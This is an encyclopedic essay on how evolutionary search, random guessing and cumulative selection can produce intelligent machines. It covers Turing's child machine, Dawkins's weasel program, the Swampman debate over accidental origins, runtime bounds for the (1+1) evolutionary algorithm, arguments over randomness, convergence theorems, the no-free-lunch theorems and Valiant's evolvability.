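# Chance and Luck in the Making of Intelligent Machines: Evolutionary Search, Random Trial and What They Guarantee

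## What chance, selection and luck mean in the making of machines

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for making a program, a neural network or some other device. A person supplies a way of varying the device and a way of scoring the results, and a computer repeatedly produces many versions, partly at random, and keeps the ones that perform best. The simplest related method is plain guessing, which draws versions at random until one works. Programmers have experimented with such searches since the 1950s. The searches are attractive for artificial intelligence because nobody has to work out beforehand how the finished machine should function, or have a theory of what intelligence is. The drawback is that people who obtain a machine this way may not know why it works, and so may have no proof that it will keep working.

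### A search small enough to do by hand

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, illustrated the parts of such a search with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Each number in the range is a candidate, or possible solution. The 151 numbers from 50 to 200 form the search space, the set of all candidates the method could try. Only 81 works (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81), so the solution density, the share of candidates that reach the required level, is 1 in 151.

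Random guessing means drawing numbers independently and checking each one, so a miss doesn't affect the next draw. The guesser needs 151 draws on average.

Cumulative selection builds on earlier attempts, so it needs a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate. One possible score here is the gap between the number and the square of its digit sum, with smaller gaps scoring better. A search might start at 75, whose digits add up to 12. The square of 12 is 144, so the gap is 69. The search then changes one digit at random and keeps the new number only if the gap shrinks. Changing 75 to 71 reduces the gap to 7, so 71 is kept. Changing 71 to 77 would increase the gap to 119, so 77 is rejected. Changing 71 to 81 closes the gap. These changes are called blind variation because the digit is picked without regard to which one would help. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer method that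 repeats this cycle of variation and cumulative selection on one candidate or a whole population.

A search from the same start can also fail. From 75 it might move to 72, with a gap of 9, and then to 62, with a gap of 2. It would then be stuck, because every change of a single digit makes the gap wider. Only changing two digits at once or starting again would get it out. If the score were only pass or fail, 75, 71 and 62 would all count the same, so selection would have no basis for choosing between them and the search would be guesswork. The method's success therefore depends heavily on how well the score and the permitted changes suit each other.

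Turing himself used the puzzle to compare random guessing with counting upwards from 51. Guessing needs no record of what one has tried, while counting never repeats a trial but may have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions. Counting does rather well on this puzzle, reaching 81 on the thirty-first trial, because the only solution lies near the start. Turing preferred the random method for machine learning because he supposed that a very large number of different behaviours would satisfy a teacher. His argument depends on that supposition, and he offered no measurement to support it. He argued separately that evolution could not search systematically, because nothing could keep track of all the genetic combinations already tried.

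Someone who understands the puzzle hardly needs to search. The answer has to be a perfect square, the range contains seven of those, and a minute's arithmetic rules out six. This is design from understood principles. Its great advantage is that the reasoning behind the answer also explains why it is right.

Most present-day AI comes from something in between. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The standard way to train one is gradient descent, which calculates how to change the weights slightly to reduce error, then makes that change. An evolutionary algorithm would instead try a change and check the result. Chance still enters gradient descent because the weights usually start at random values and the training examples arrive in random order, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different networks. Nobody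 writes the final weights by hand, so gradient descent also leaves its users with a machine they did not design in detail. Unlike evolutionary search, it requires an error that changes smoothly. The digit sum in Turing's puzzle drops from 16 to 8 between 79 and 80, which gives gradient descent no useful slope to follow.

### Turing's two proposals

*Intelligent machinery* (Turing, 1948), an unpublished report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, described "unorganised machines", which were networks of simple, neuron-like elements with largely random connections. Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is such a machine, and that education by rewards and punishments would then organise it. In one case he continued this process until the machine resembled the ACE, a computer he had designed for the laboratory. He also expected that a computer program could simulate both the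 network and its training.

The 1948 report distinguishes intellectual, genetical and cultural search. Intellectual search is a single mind looking for a solution. Genetical search is evolution, which tries combinations of genes, with survival as the fitness function. Cultural search is carried out by a whole community, whose members learn techniques from one another. Grouping evolution with thought was bold, because it implied that a process with no understanding and a mathematician at a desk are both searching, though in different ways.

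By 1950 Turing had a practical reason to propose educating a machine rather than programming it in full. He guessed that a program able to converse convincingly would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. At his own working rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that sixty programmers would take fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educating it. Nobody could expect to get a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

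Turing hoped this would go faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter can also make changes that are not random. Turing argued that someone who has found out why a machine does badly will probably have an idea of what sort of change would help. This is guided variation, in which changes come from a source that has knowledge of what tends to help. Turing was thinking of a person, but a language model can now fill the same role.

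Turing did not estimate how much faster the process would be, and he had little experience on which to base an estimate. He had taught one child machine "a few things", but he thought the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He noted that if a pupil is taught only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches it cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. His example was a child learning to recite a poem by playing Twenty Questions, with every "no" taking the form of a blow. The same restriction applies to an evolutionary algorithm that receives only one number about each candidate.

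Turing acknowledged that the teacher of a learning machine will often be very largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. He wrote the rules of his conversational test to allow a machine whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it works because their method was "largely experimental".

### Chance in the search, lucky answers and lucky origins

A machine obtained in this way can be called a product of luck in several senses, and not all of them are reasons to trust it less.

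Chance inside a search is the mildest kind of chance. Turing imagined a computer with an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains such a random element, since using the decimal digits of π would produce a similar effect. An evolutionary algorithm could likewise run on a fixed list of digits prepared years earlier and do just as well. If it succeeds with nearly every list, its success is not a fluke. Nor does the way a solution is found affect whether it is correct, so 81 solves the puzzle even if someone found it by chance.

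A lucky answer can be correct without making the next answer any more likely to be correct. Suppose someone answers 100 true/false questions by tossing a fair coin for each. The probability of getting all of them right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 in 10³¹. Even if that happened, the chance of guessing question 101 correctly would still be one half, the same as after a very low score.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, makes the same point about Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that types at random could, with extremely small probability, give sensible replies throughout. Shieber therefore distinguishes giving sensible replies in one test from having the capacity to reply sensibly to any question. A longer test makes the judge less likely to be fooled, but a string of good replies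 is still not the same thing as that capacity.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between knowing something and being right by luck. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player names the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck because he is fond of jacks, and happens to be right. Hardly anyone would say that he knew the card. Mylan Engel calls this veritic luck, meaning that, given the believer's evidence, it is just luck that the belief is true. In Duncan Pritchard's version, the belief would have been false in nearly all nearby possible situations where it was formed in the same way. A coin-tosser who believed that all 100 answers were right would fit both descriptions, since almost any other run of tosses would have produced a mistake.

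A perfect score is still evidence of ability. If one person sits the test once and gets 100 out of 100, some ability is a far better explanation than coin-tossing. The evidence is weaker when somebody picks the best sheet from a large pile, as a search that keeps high scorers does repeatedly. On a ten-question test, a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of full marks, so a thousand guessers will more likely than not include at least one with a perfect sheet.

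Luck can also lie in how a thing came to exist. The standard thought experiment is in Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Donald Davidson stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

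Davidson still thought that he and Swampman differed. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He does not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman meant anything by his sounds or had any thoughts. But he added in a footnote that an object made by accident or artifice could think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history by dealing with the things his words are supposed to be about.

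Ruth Millikan takes a stricter view in *On Swampkinds* and concludes that Swampman does not think at all. She had described an accidental double of her own in 1984, which in her view chiefly lacked an evolutionary past. Human brains have parts that exist because similar parts helped ancestors form concepts and weed out contradictions, and she holds that this history determines whether a brain is working properly. Swampman's brain has no such history, so nothing determines whether he is using it correctly, and he thinks neither truly nor falsely. She also argues that human psychology does not apply to him. Observing a few humans supports conclusions about others because copying and selection keep members of a species alike, but no such process connects humans in general with Swampman, who resembles only Davidson.

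Many people find this very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which philosophers otherwise friendly to naturalistic accounts of the mind gave Swampman as their most important reason for rejecting the historical one. On the opposing view, what matters is a being's present abilities and organisation, and Swampman has everything Davidson had a moment earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out an argument that supports this intuition. If conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body, then Swampman has experiences. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that seeming is already a state with content. Defenders of the historical account can deny either step. Some philosophers keep the notion of biological function but define it without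 reference to the past. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness.

The claim that present abilities suffice for intelligence needs a qualification. Shieber discusses a machine imagined by Ned Block that stores a reply for every conversation of up to an hour. It can pass any test of that length, but few would call it intelligent. Block objects to what is inside the machine now, which is only an impossibly large store of replies. His objection gives no reason to doubt Swampman's intelligence, because Swampman's brain works just as Davidson's did.

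Machines make the dispute less fanciful. Two identical programs could have different origins, one in long cumulative selection and the other in a single random guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some historical theorists accept learning and other kinds of selection, besides biological evolution, as sources of function. On their view, the selected program might have states with content while its twin had none. David Papineau defends the historical theory by saying that it describes the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman cannot refute it. That reply would not work if somebody really had drawn a working program at random. The argument over language models has a similar structure. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) examines whether the text they produce is meaningful, and observes that even if meaning depends partly on things outside a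 system, the system's internal features still matter. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether passing Turing's test would make a model intelligent.

On the question of trust, however, the two camps agree. Neither supposes that Swampman would do arithmetic any worse than Davidson. His next answer is as likely to be right as Davidson's would have been, whereas the coin-tosser's next answer is still left to chance. Peter Unger made the corresponding point about people in 1968, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The sole survivor of a plane crash is lucky to exist, and someone whose brain a bullet narrowly missed is lucky to be able to think, yet both can know things. A machine's accidental origin is a reason to examine it carefully, since there is no designer's reasoning to rely on, but it is not evidence that the machine is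 unreliable.

### What a guarantee can be about

When someone says that a search "works", they may be describing the search method, the machine it finds, or one output of that machine. A guarantee about the method is easy to give for Turing's puzzle, because after 700 random draws the probability of having found 81 is above 99 per cent. Such a guarantee is only as good as the check that ends the search, since a method that uses a short exam as its check can be relied on only to find something that passes that exam.

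A guarantee about a machine has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Shieber shows how a random sample can support one by comparing it to darts thrown at random at a partly red board, where the share that lands on red indicates how much of the board is red. If a machine answers fewer than half of all possible questions correctly, the probability that it gets more than three quarters of k randomly chosen questions right is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 140 million for 300. It assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the machine will later face, and that nobody chose the machine for its score on them. A machine that passes may still answer many questions wrongly, because the bound concerns only the share it gets right. A mathematical proof about the program could cover every input, if anyone can find one.

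We can be certain that an output is correct even if the machine that produced it is unreliable. Every answer on the coin-tosser's perfect sheet may pass checking, but the coin-tosser is still guessing. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 can also be wrong about the one case that matters to its user. When an answer is easy to check, its source hardly matters. Anyone can confirm 81 with one addition and one multiplication, even if it came from a program that gets every other puzzle wrong.

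## How many trials random guessing and cumulative selection need

When an answer is easy to check, random guessing can find it, but it can take a long time. Suppose a share p of all candidates would pass the check. The first guess uses one trial and fails with probability 1 − p, which leaves the guesser where they started. The expected number of trials E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance that N guesses all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is small, this is only about 63 per cent after 1/p guesses. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/p guesses, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 4.6/p.

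The size of the search space does not appear in these formulas. If one candidate in a thousand is good, a guesser needs a thousand trials on average, whether the space holds a million candidates or 10⁴⁰. This is why Turing's supposition that a great many behaviours would satisfy a teacher mattered so much. But p shrinks very fast as the number of parts that must all be right grows. If each part has an even chance of being right, a solution with 12 parts takes 4,096 trials on average, and one with 100 parts takes about 10³⁰.

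Random guessing needs many more guessers to find even slightly longer strings. Arthur (2026) calculates in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that, with a 26-letter alphabet, a billion random trials can be expected to find a particular string of about six letters. A billion guessers making a billion trials each would find one of only about twelve letters, because each extra letter multiplies the expected number of trials by 26.

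### Dawkins's sentence

The British biologist Richard Dawkins made the contrast between guessing and cumulative selection famous in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each of its 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. A computer making ten million random guesses a second would need roughly 4 × 10²⁵ years on average to produce the line, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

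Dawkins's program began with a random string, made many copies of it with occasional errors, kept whichever copy most resembled the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In one run, the string had become MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL by generation 20, and it matched the target at generation 43. If each generation had contained 100 copies, the run would have used about 4,300 trials.

Random guessing has to get all 28 characters right in the same trial, so the odds multiply, while cumulative selection can get them right at different times. Arthur illustrates this with a lock that has one lettered wheel for each character, on which correct wheels stay put while the others spin again. He leaves out the spaces, so his lock has 23 wheels. At one try a second, guessing would take about 10²⁵ years. The cumulative method takes about ten minutes if the letters have to be found in a fixed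 order, and about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, if they can be found in any order. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, prove that when the order doesn't matter, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. For a word of 20,000 letters from a 40-letter alphabet, they get about 390 rounds. Guessing whole words would take a number of trials with more than 32,000 digits.

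Dawkins's own program had no step that fixed correct letters in place. A copying error could change a correct letter, but that copy would usually lose to a sibling that had kept the letter. This works only while errors are fairly rare. Above a certain error rate, which Arthur calculates for his lock, the search loses matches as fast as it makes them and becomes effectively random.

An obvious objection is that the program already contains the sentence it is supposed to find, so nobody could use it to find a sentence they did not already know. Dawkins agreed that the model was "misleading in important ways", because evolution does not compare organisms with a distant target. Arthur replies that the model is instead meant to show how long random variation would take to get from a simple beginning to something complex and unlikely. That is fair, but it only partly meets the objection, because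 the short times hold only if the score rises with each correct letter, and Dawkins's program needs the stored target to compute such a score.

Still, a search needs only a score, which can sometimes be computed without a target. For example, anyone can work out the gap between a number and the square of its digit sum without knowing that the answer to Turing's puzzle is 81. In a later book, Dawkins described programs that evolved spider webs and scored them by how many flies they caught, without storing an ideal web.

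The objection is still useful because it draws attention to where the information comes from. Picking one string out of 10⁴⁰ takes about 133 bits, or the answers to 133 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A score between 0 and 28 can supply almost five bits per trial, whereas a pass-or-fail result supplies almost none, since each failure rules out only one string.

### A search with a known running time

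Mathematicians' most exact results on how many trials cumulative selection needs are for a very simple method, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one child. The candidates are strings of n bits, each 0 or 1, and the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Choose the first string by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n.
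3. Score the copy. If it scores at least as well as the parent, it replaces the parent.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the score is good enough.

The standard test problem, OneMax, scores a string by its number of ones. Suppose k zeros remain. The copy will be better if one of those zeros flips and nothing else does. The probability of this is k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/k trials. Adding up the waits for every k from n down to 1 gives at most en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or roughly e·n·ln n when n is large.

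For n = 100 the sum comes to about 1,410 trials. The true figure is lower, because a random start already has about 50 ones and some copies gain more than one at a time. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a more precise formula, which works out at about 1,070. Guessing would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The algorithm slows down as fewer zeros remain. With 50 left, it finds an improvement about every four trials, but the last zero alone takes about 270 trials, a quarter of the whole run.

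Hwang and Witt point out that the OneMax result also holds for any hidden pattern when the score is the number of bits that match it, because the algorithm treats ones and zeros in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on the solution being as obvious as a string of a hundred ones.

*A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (Sudholt, 2011) shows that flipping each bit with probability 1/n is the best choice for OneMax when n is large, because it maximises the chance of changing one particular bit and leaving the rest alone. If each of the 100 bits flipped with probability one tenth, the final step alone would take about 340,000 trials. At a probability of one half, every copy would be a new random string, and the algorithm would be guessing at random.

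### Where partial credit is missing or misleading

Now suppose that one string scores 1 and all the others score 0, which is called a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Every copy ties with its parent until the search hits the needle, so the current string changes at random. If the needle is equally likely to be any of the strings, even a search that never repeats a trial must check half of them on average, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. The (1+1) algorithm needs more trials on average because it keeps no record and sometimes tries the same string again.

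A deceptive problem, in which partial credit leads away from the goal, is much worse than one with no partial credit. In one example, each string's score is its number of zeros, except that the string of all ones gets the highest score. The algorithm will almost always climb to the string of all zeros, in about a thousand trials. Every other string except the goal now scores lower, so the algorithm can only advance by flipping all 100 bits in a single copy. The probability of that is 1 in 100¹⁰⁰, so the expected wait is 10²⁰⁰ trials. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) note in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* that on the hardest functions of n bits the algorithm needs about nⁿ trials, while checking every string needs only 2ⁿ.

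Milder traps take fewer trials to escape. If the search can escape only by changing two particular bits together, the wait is about 27,000 trials for n = 100. With three bits it is about 2.7 million, and with ten it is about 2.5 × 10²⁰. A common remedy is to restart from a new random string whenever progress stops. Each run is then a kind of guess, and the 1/p calculation applies to runs instead of single candidates. If one starting point in a thousand leads to the goal, the search will need about a thousand runs.

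Useful intermediate steps are not always enough, either. Arthur compares changing HEAD into TAIL through any strings of letters with doing it only through real words, as in HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The second rule is closer to biology, where every ancestor had to be able to live. A path through real words may be very long, or may not exist. Hwang and colleagues also discuss artificial "long path" problems, in which the score rises at every step but the path winds through so many strings that, in some versions, following it takes exponential time. They cite other problems that the (1+1) algorithm solves only in exponential time, but that an algorithm that also combines parts of two parents solves in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

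The same algorithm, searching strings of 100 bits, may need a thousand, 10³⁰ or 10²⁰⁰ trials, depending on the scoring rule. Anyone hoping to evolve an intelligent machine has to ask whether there is a sequence of partly capable machines, each within reach of the one before, and whether the fitness function ranks them in the right order. The size of the search space doesn't settle this. A theorem that the search will eventually succeed doesn't help much either, because it can hold even when the search needs 10²⁰⁰ trials. Researchers can sometimes measure how common good candidates are, as they have done near the weights of trained networks.

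### Whether randomness itself helps

All of these methods involve chance, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that chance itself contributes nothing to their success. He argued that a random method beats a deterministic one only when the deterministic one does something stupid, and that anyone who notices the mistake can use that knowledge to design a better deterministic method.

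Yudkowsky's example is a lock with four settings of 20 numbers each, which gives 160,000 combinations. Someone who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Random entries open it after 160,000 tries on average. Going through the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and at most 160,000. If a dial lock accepts numbers up to two places off, it is better to try only every fifth number. Each of these improvements uses a fact about the lock. Yudkowsky adds that programmers whose search performs poorly adjust the rule for choosing among neighbours rather than look for a better source of noise.

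OneMax supports his claim. A deterministic method can flip the bits one at a time from left to right and undo any flip that lowers the score. It finds a hidden pattern of 100 bits within 101 trials, while the (1+1) algorithm needs about 1,070. Even when two particular bits must change together, trying all 4,950 pairs in order takes fewer trials than the 27,000 needed to flip the right pair by chance.

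There is also a general argument that, for any randomised method, some deterministic method does at least as well on average. Fixing the coin tosses in advance makes a randomised method deterministic, so its average performance is an average over many deterministic methods, and they can't all be worse than that average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposed Yudkowsky in the comments under a follow-up post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, fully accepted this. But the argument assumes that one knows how likely each possible problem is, and it doesn't identify the good deterministic method, which may be very hard to find.

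Aaronson gave an example in which that ignorance matters. The task is to find which half of an n-bit string contains its ones, given that exactly a quarter of the bits are ones and they all lie in the same half. For any deterministic method, there is some string on which it must look at n/4 + 1 bits, or 250,001 bits if the string has a million, because the first n/4 could all be zeros. Looking at random positions finds a one after about four looks on average, whatever the string and however long it is.

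Yudkowsky answered that this "worst case" amounts to an opponent who knows everything about the method except its random bits. He made the same complaint about the weighted majority algorithm, which combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts and halves the weight of each expert who gets one wrong. If the best of 16 experts makes 20 mistakes, always following the side with more weight guarantees at most 57 mistakes. Choosing a side at random in proportion to the weights guarantees at most about 33 on average. He pointed out that this advantage vanishes if the opponent gets a copy of the random numbers, and he predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems. One commenter ran a few simulations, and the deterministic version did do better. But the simulated experts made their errors independently, so the simulations didn't include the patterns of error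 that randomising is meant to guard against.

Such patterns can arise without any opponent. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, repeatedly splits a list around one of its items. A simple version that always picks the first item is very slow on lists that are already in order, which are common. Picking the item at random avoids this problem without anyone having to know which lists will come. Wei Dai, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, made the general point that a simple program has simple worst inputs, which the world may well produce by itself. Once the program randomises, only a malicious superintelligence could be relied on to produce its worst inputs.

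Jacob Steinhardt's *The Power of Noise* (2014) adds an example from software design. A component that works only for a certain mix of inputs is hard to reuse, and users can't tell from any single input whether the mix is right. He also mentions trials of job training, in which researchers assign people at random because they can't list every other influence on earnings. In rock-paper-scissors, a player has reason to randomise against a better opponent.

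Yudkowsky allowed from the beginning for opponents, and for cases where working out the better choice takes more effort than it saves. He and Aaronson disagree about how much those exceptions cover. Yudkowsky expects that if an environment can't be treated as random, it will usually have enough structure to be worth exploiting. Aaronson thinks programmers normally have only a very vague idea of what inputs their programs will get. Aaronson's description seems more accurate for the search for an intelligent machine, since nobody has a good idea of which programs are intelligent.

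In the P versus BPP question, computer scientists ask whether every problem that a randomised method can solve in polynomial time also has a deterministic method that runs in polynomial time. In 2008 Aaronson expected the answer to be yes, but nobody could prove it.

Results from 2026 settle some narrower questions of the same kind. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI had proved that randomness adds nothing for programs with very little working memory. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, noted that a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed. Five researchers found a fast deterministic method for pairing up two groups of people using many processors at once, which Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, says had been an open problem since the 1980s. In November three others published a deterministic method for finding the cheapest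 way to connect a network, with a running time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that a randomised method that fast was already known, but that finding a deterministic one had been a huge open problem for decades. He quotes the three researchers as saying that an AI model, 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that good deterministic methods exist, but also his critics' claim that such methods are hard to find. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes in support, thought that for any randomised way of doing something there is a nonrandomised way that "delivers better performance but requires more thought".

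## What theorems about search do and do not promise

Exact running times, like the one for OneMax, hold only for particular scoring rules. Mathematicians have also proved much more general theorems, some about nearly every evolutionary algorithm and some about every problem a search could face. Some people cite these theorems to promise that random search must eventually succeed, and others to argue that it could never produce a mind. Whether those arguments work depends mostly on the theorems' assumptions.

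### Success in the limit

The most encouraging of these theorems states that an evolutionary algorithm will find the best candidate with probability one. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proves a version for genetic algorithms, which work on a population of bit strings. In each generation, crossover combines parts of different strings, mutation flips each bit independently with some fixed probability, and selection draws the survivors at random, favouring strings with higher scores. The search space is finite and the fitness function never changes.

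Rudolph began with a negative result. In an endless run, the algorithm finds and loses the best string infinitely often, and the probability that the current population contains it settles at some value below one. This happens because mutation can turn any population into any other in one step, though usually with a minute probability. Suppose a population consists of ten copies of the best 100-bit string, and each bit flips with probability 1/100. Each copy survives mutation intact with probability 0.37, so there is about a 1 in 100 chance that mutation damages all ten at once.

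The remedy is to store the best string found so far where mutation can't change it. The probability that the stored string is the best one in the whole space then tends to one. *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (Rudolph, 1996) gives conditions under which the same is true in any kind of search space, for methods that always keep the best candidate.

Suppose that on every trial, whatever has happened before, the method has a probability of at least q of producing the best candidate. The chance of missing it N times in a row is then at most (1 − q)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. This argument does not depend on selection, so it applies to random guessing too. Judged by this theorem alone, guessing would look better than the (1+1) algorithm, because its q is larger. On strings of 100 bits, q is about 1 in 10³⁰ for guessing. For the (1+1) algorithm, the only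 figure that holds from every starting string is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, the probability of flipping all 100 bits at once.

A search that changes one digit at a time and gets stuck at 62 in Turing's puzzle doesn't meet the condition on q, because its chance of reaching 81 has dropped to zero. A chance above zero on every trial isn't enough either. If the chance were 1/4 on the first trial, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the search would still have a 50% chance of never succeeding.

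Rudolph himself wrote that knowing a method converges is "not of practical interest", because anyone can list all the solutions in a finite space in finite time. The theorem is even less useful to someone looking for an intelligent machine. It concerns the highest-scoring candidate, which needn't be intelligent if the fitness function rewards something else or the search space contains no intelligent program. Searchers also can't use the theorem to decide when to stop, because unless they know the highest possible score, they can't tell whether their best candidate has reached it.

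### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no reasonable search method is faster than the others on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible problem.

"No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" considers problems with finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores. A problem is any assignment of scores to candidates. A method tries candidates one at a time, without repeats, and uses all the earlier candidates and their scores to choose the next. Its performance depends only on the scores, not on computing time. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a, after m trials on problem f, has seen the sequence of scores d. The theorem states that the sum of P(d | f, m, a) over all problems f is the same for every method a. All methods therefore have the same average performance over all problems,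 whatever measure one applies to the scores.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, stand in a row and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. One method tries A and then B. Another starts at C, moves to its neighbour B if C scores 1, and jumps to A if C scores 0. The second method relies on the idea that good candidates tend to be next to each other.

| Scores of A, B, C | Scores seen by trying A, then B | Scores seen by starting at C |
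|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible pairs of scores appears twice in each column. Each method finds a 1 within two trials on six of the eight problems. Starting at C does better on 0, 0, 1 and worse on 0, 1, 0, and these differences cancel out.

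They cancel because giving the eight problems equal weight is the same as tossing a separate coin for each candidate's score. The result at C then carries no information about A or B, so it can't matter where the search goes next. Wolpert and Macready point out that, on this average, hill climbing is no better at finding a high score than a method that always moves downhill. Choosing at random does equally well.

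Now suppose that scores never fall from left to right. Only four problems remain: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. With this small amount of structure, the order of search matters, because starting at C finds a 1 on three of the problems, while trying A and then B finds one on only two.

The theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost all of them lack the structure that real problems have. If the candidates are strings of 100 bits and the score is pass or fail, there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible problems. For almost all of them, the shortest description is hardly shorter than the full list of about 10³⁰ results. Any fitness function that someone has written as a computer program belongs to the tiny minority with much shorter descriptions. Within such a minority, some methods can be far better than others. On OneMax, for example, flipping one bit at a time is far faster than guessing.

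Wolpert and Macready agree that it is "certainly true" that the problems people work on are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. But they prove that it isn't enough for a problem to have some structure. Averaged over all the ways in which problems might be structured, the methods again perform equally well. To do better, the searcher has to know something about the structure and choose a method that exploits it, or pick a suitable method by luck.

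Evolutionary algorithms suit problems in which small changes to a good candidate often produce another good one. The no-free-lunch theorem gives no evidence about whether searching for programs is such a problem. An algorithm that evolves good antennas may be useless for evolving minds, and Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from a method's success on a few sample problems.

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* distinguishes this theorem from a related one about learning from examples, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It traces the idea back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past regularities give us no reason to infer anything about cases we haven't observed. In machine learning, this means that a learner can't predict unseen cases without an inductive bias, which is a preference for some of the patterns that fit its data over others.

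### What can evolve in a reasonable time

Neither theorem shows which abilities selection can produce in a reasonable time. Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) proposed a theory that does so for simple kinds of behaviour. Valiant, a computer scientist who had earlier founded the mathematical study of learning from examples, treated evolution as a restricted form of such learning.

In his model, an organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of n proteins is present, and must answer yes or no. An "ideal function" f gives the best answer to each combination, while the organism follows its own rule, r. If yes is +1, no is −1, and D(x) is the probability of combination x, the rule's performance is the sum of f(x) × r(x) × D(x) over all combinations. This equals the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one, so a perfect rule scores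 1 and random guessing scores 0.

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule.
2. Each variant meets a sample of conditions, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If any variants beat the current rule by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, the process picks among those that are no more than that margin worse, including the current rule itself.

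A class of functions is evolvable if this process can approach every function in it from any starting rule. For any error ε, the final performance must exceed 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The number of variants, the sample sizes and the number of generations may grow only polynomially in n and 1/ε. Selection uses only each variant's total, without information about which conditions the variant got wrong.

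Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of variable values are equally common. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs yes only if every variable on some list is yes. Mutation can add a variable to the list, drop one or swap one for another, which gives about n² variants. Suppose the ideal rule is "x₁ and x₄" and the organism starts with "x₂", whose performance is 0. Adding x₁ raises the performance to 1/2, adding x₄ raises it to 3/4, and dropping x₂ makes it perfect. The process may pick up irrelevant variables, because a rule that outputs yes too rarely can perform better than one that outputs yes too often, but it drops them once all the right ones are present.

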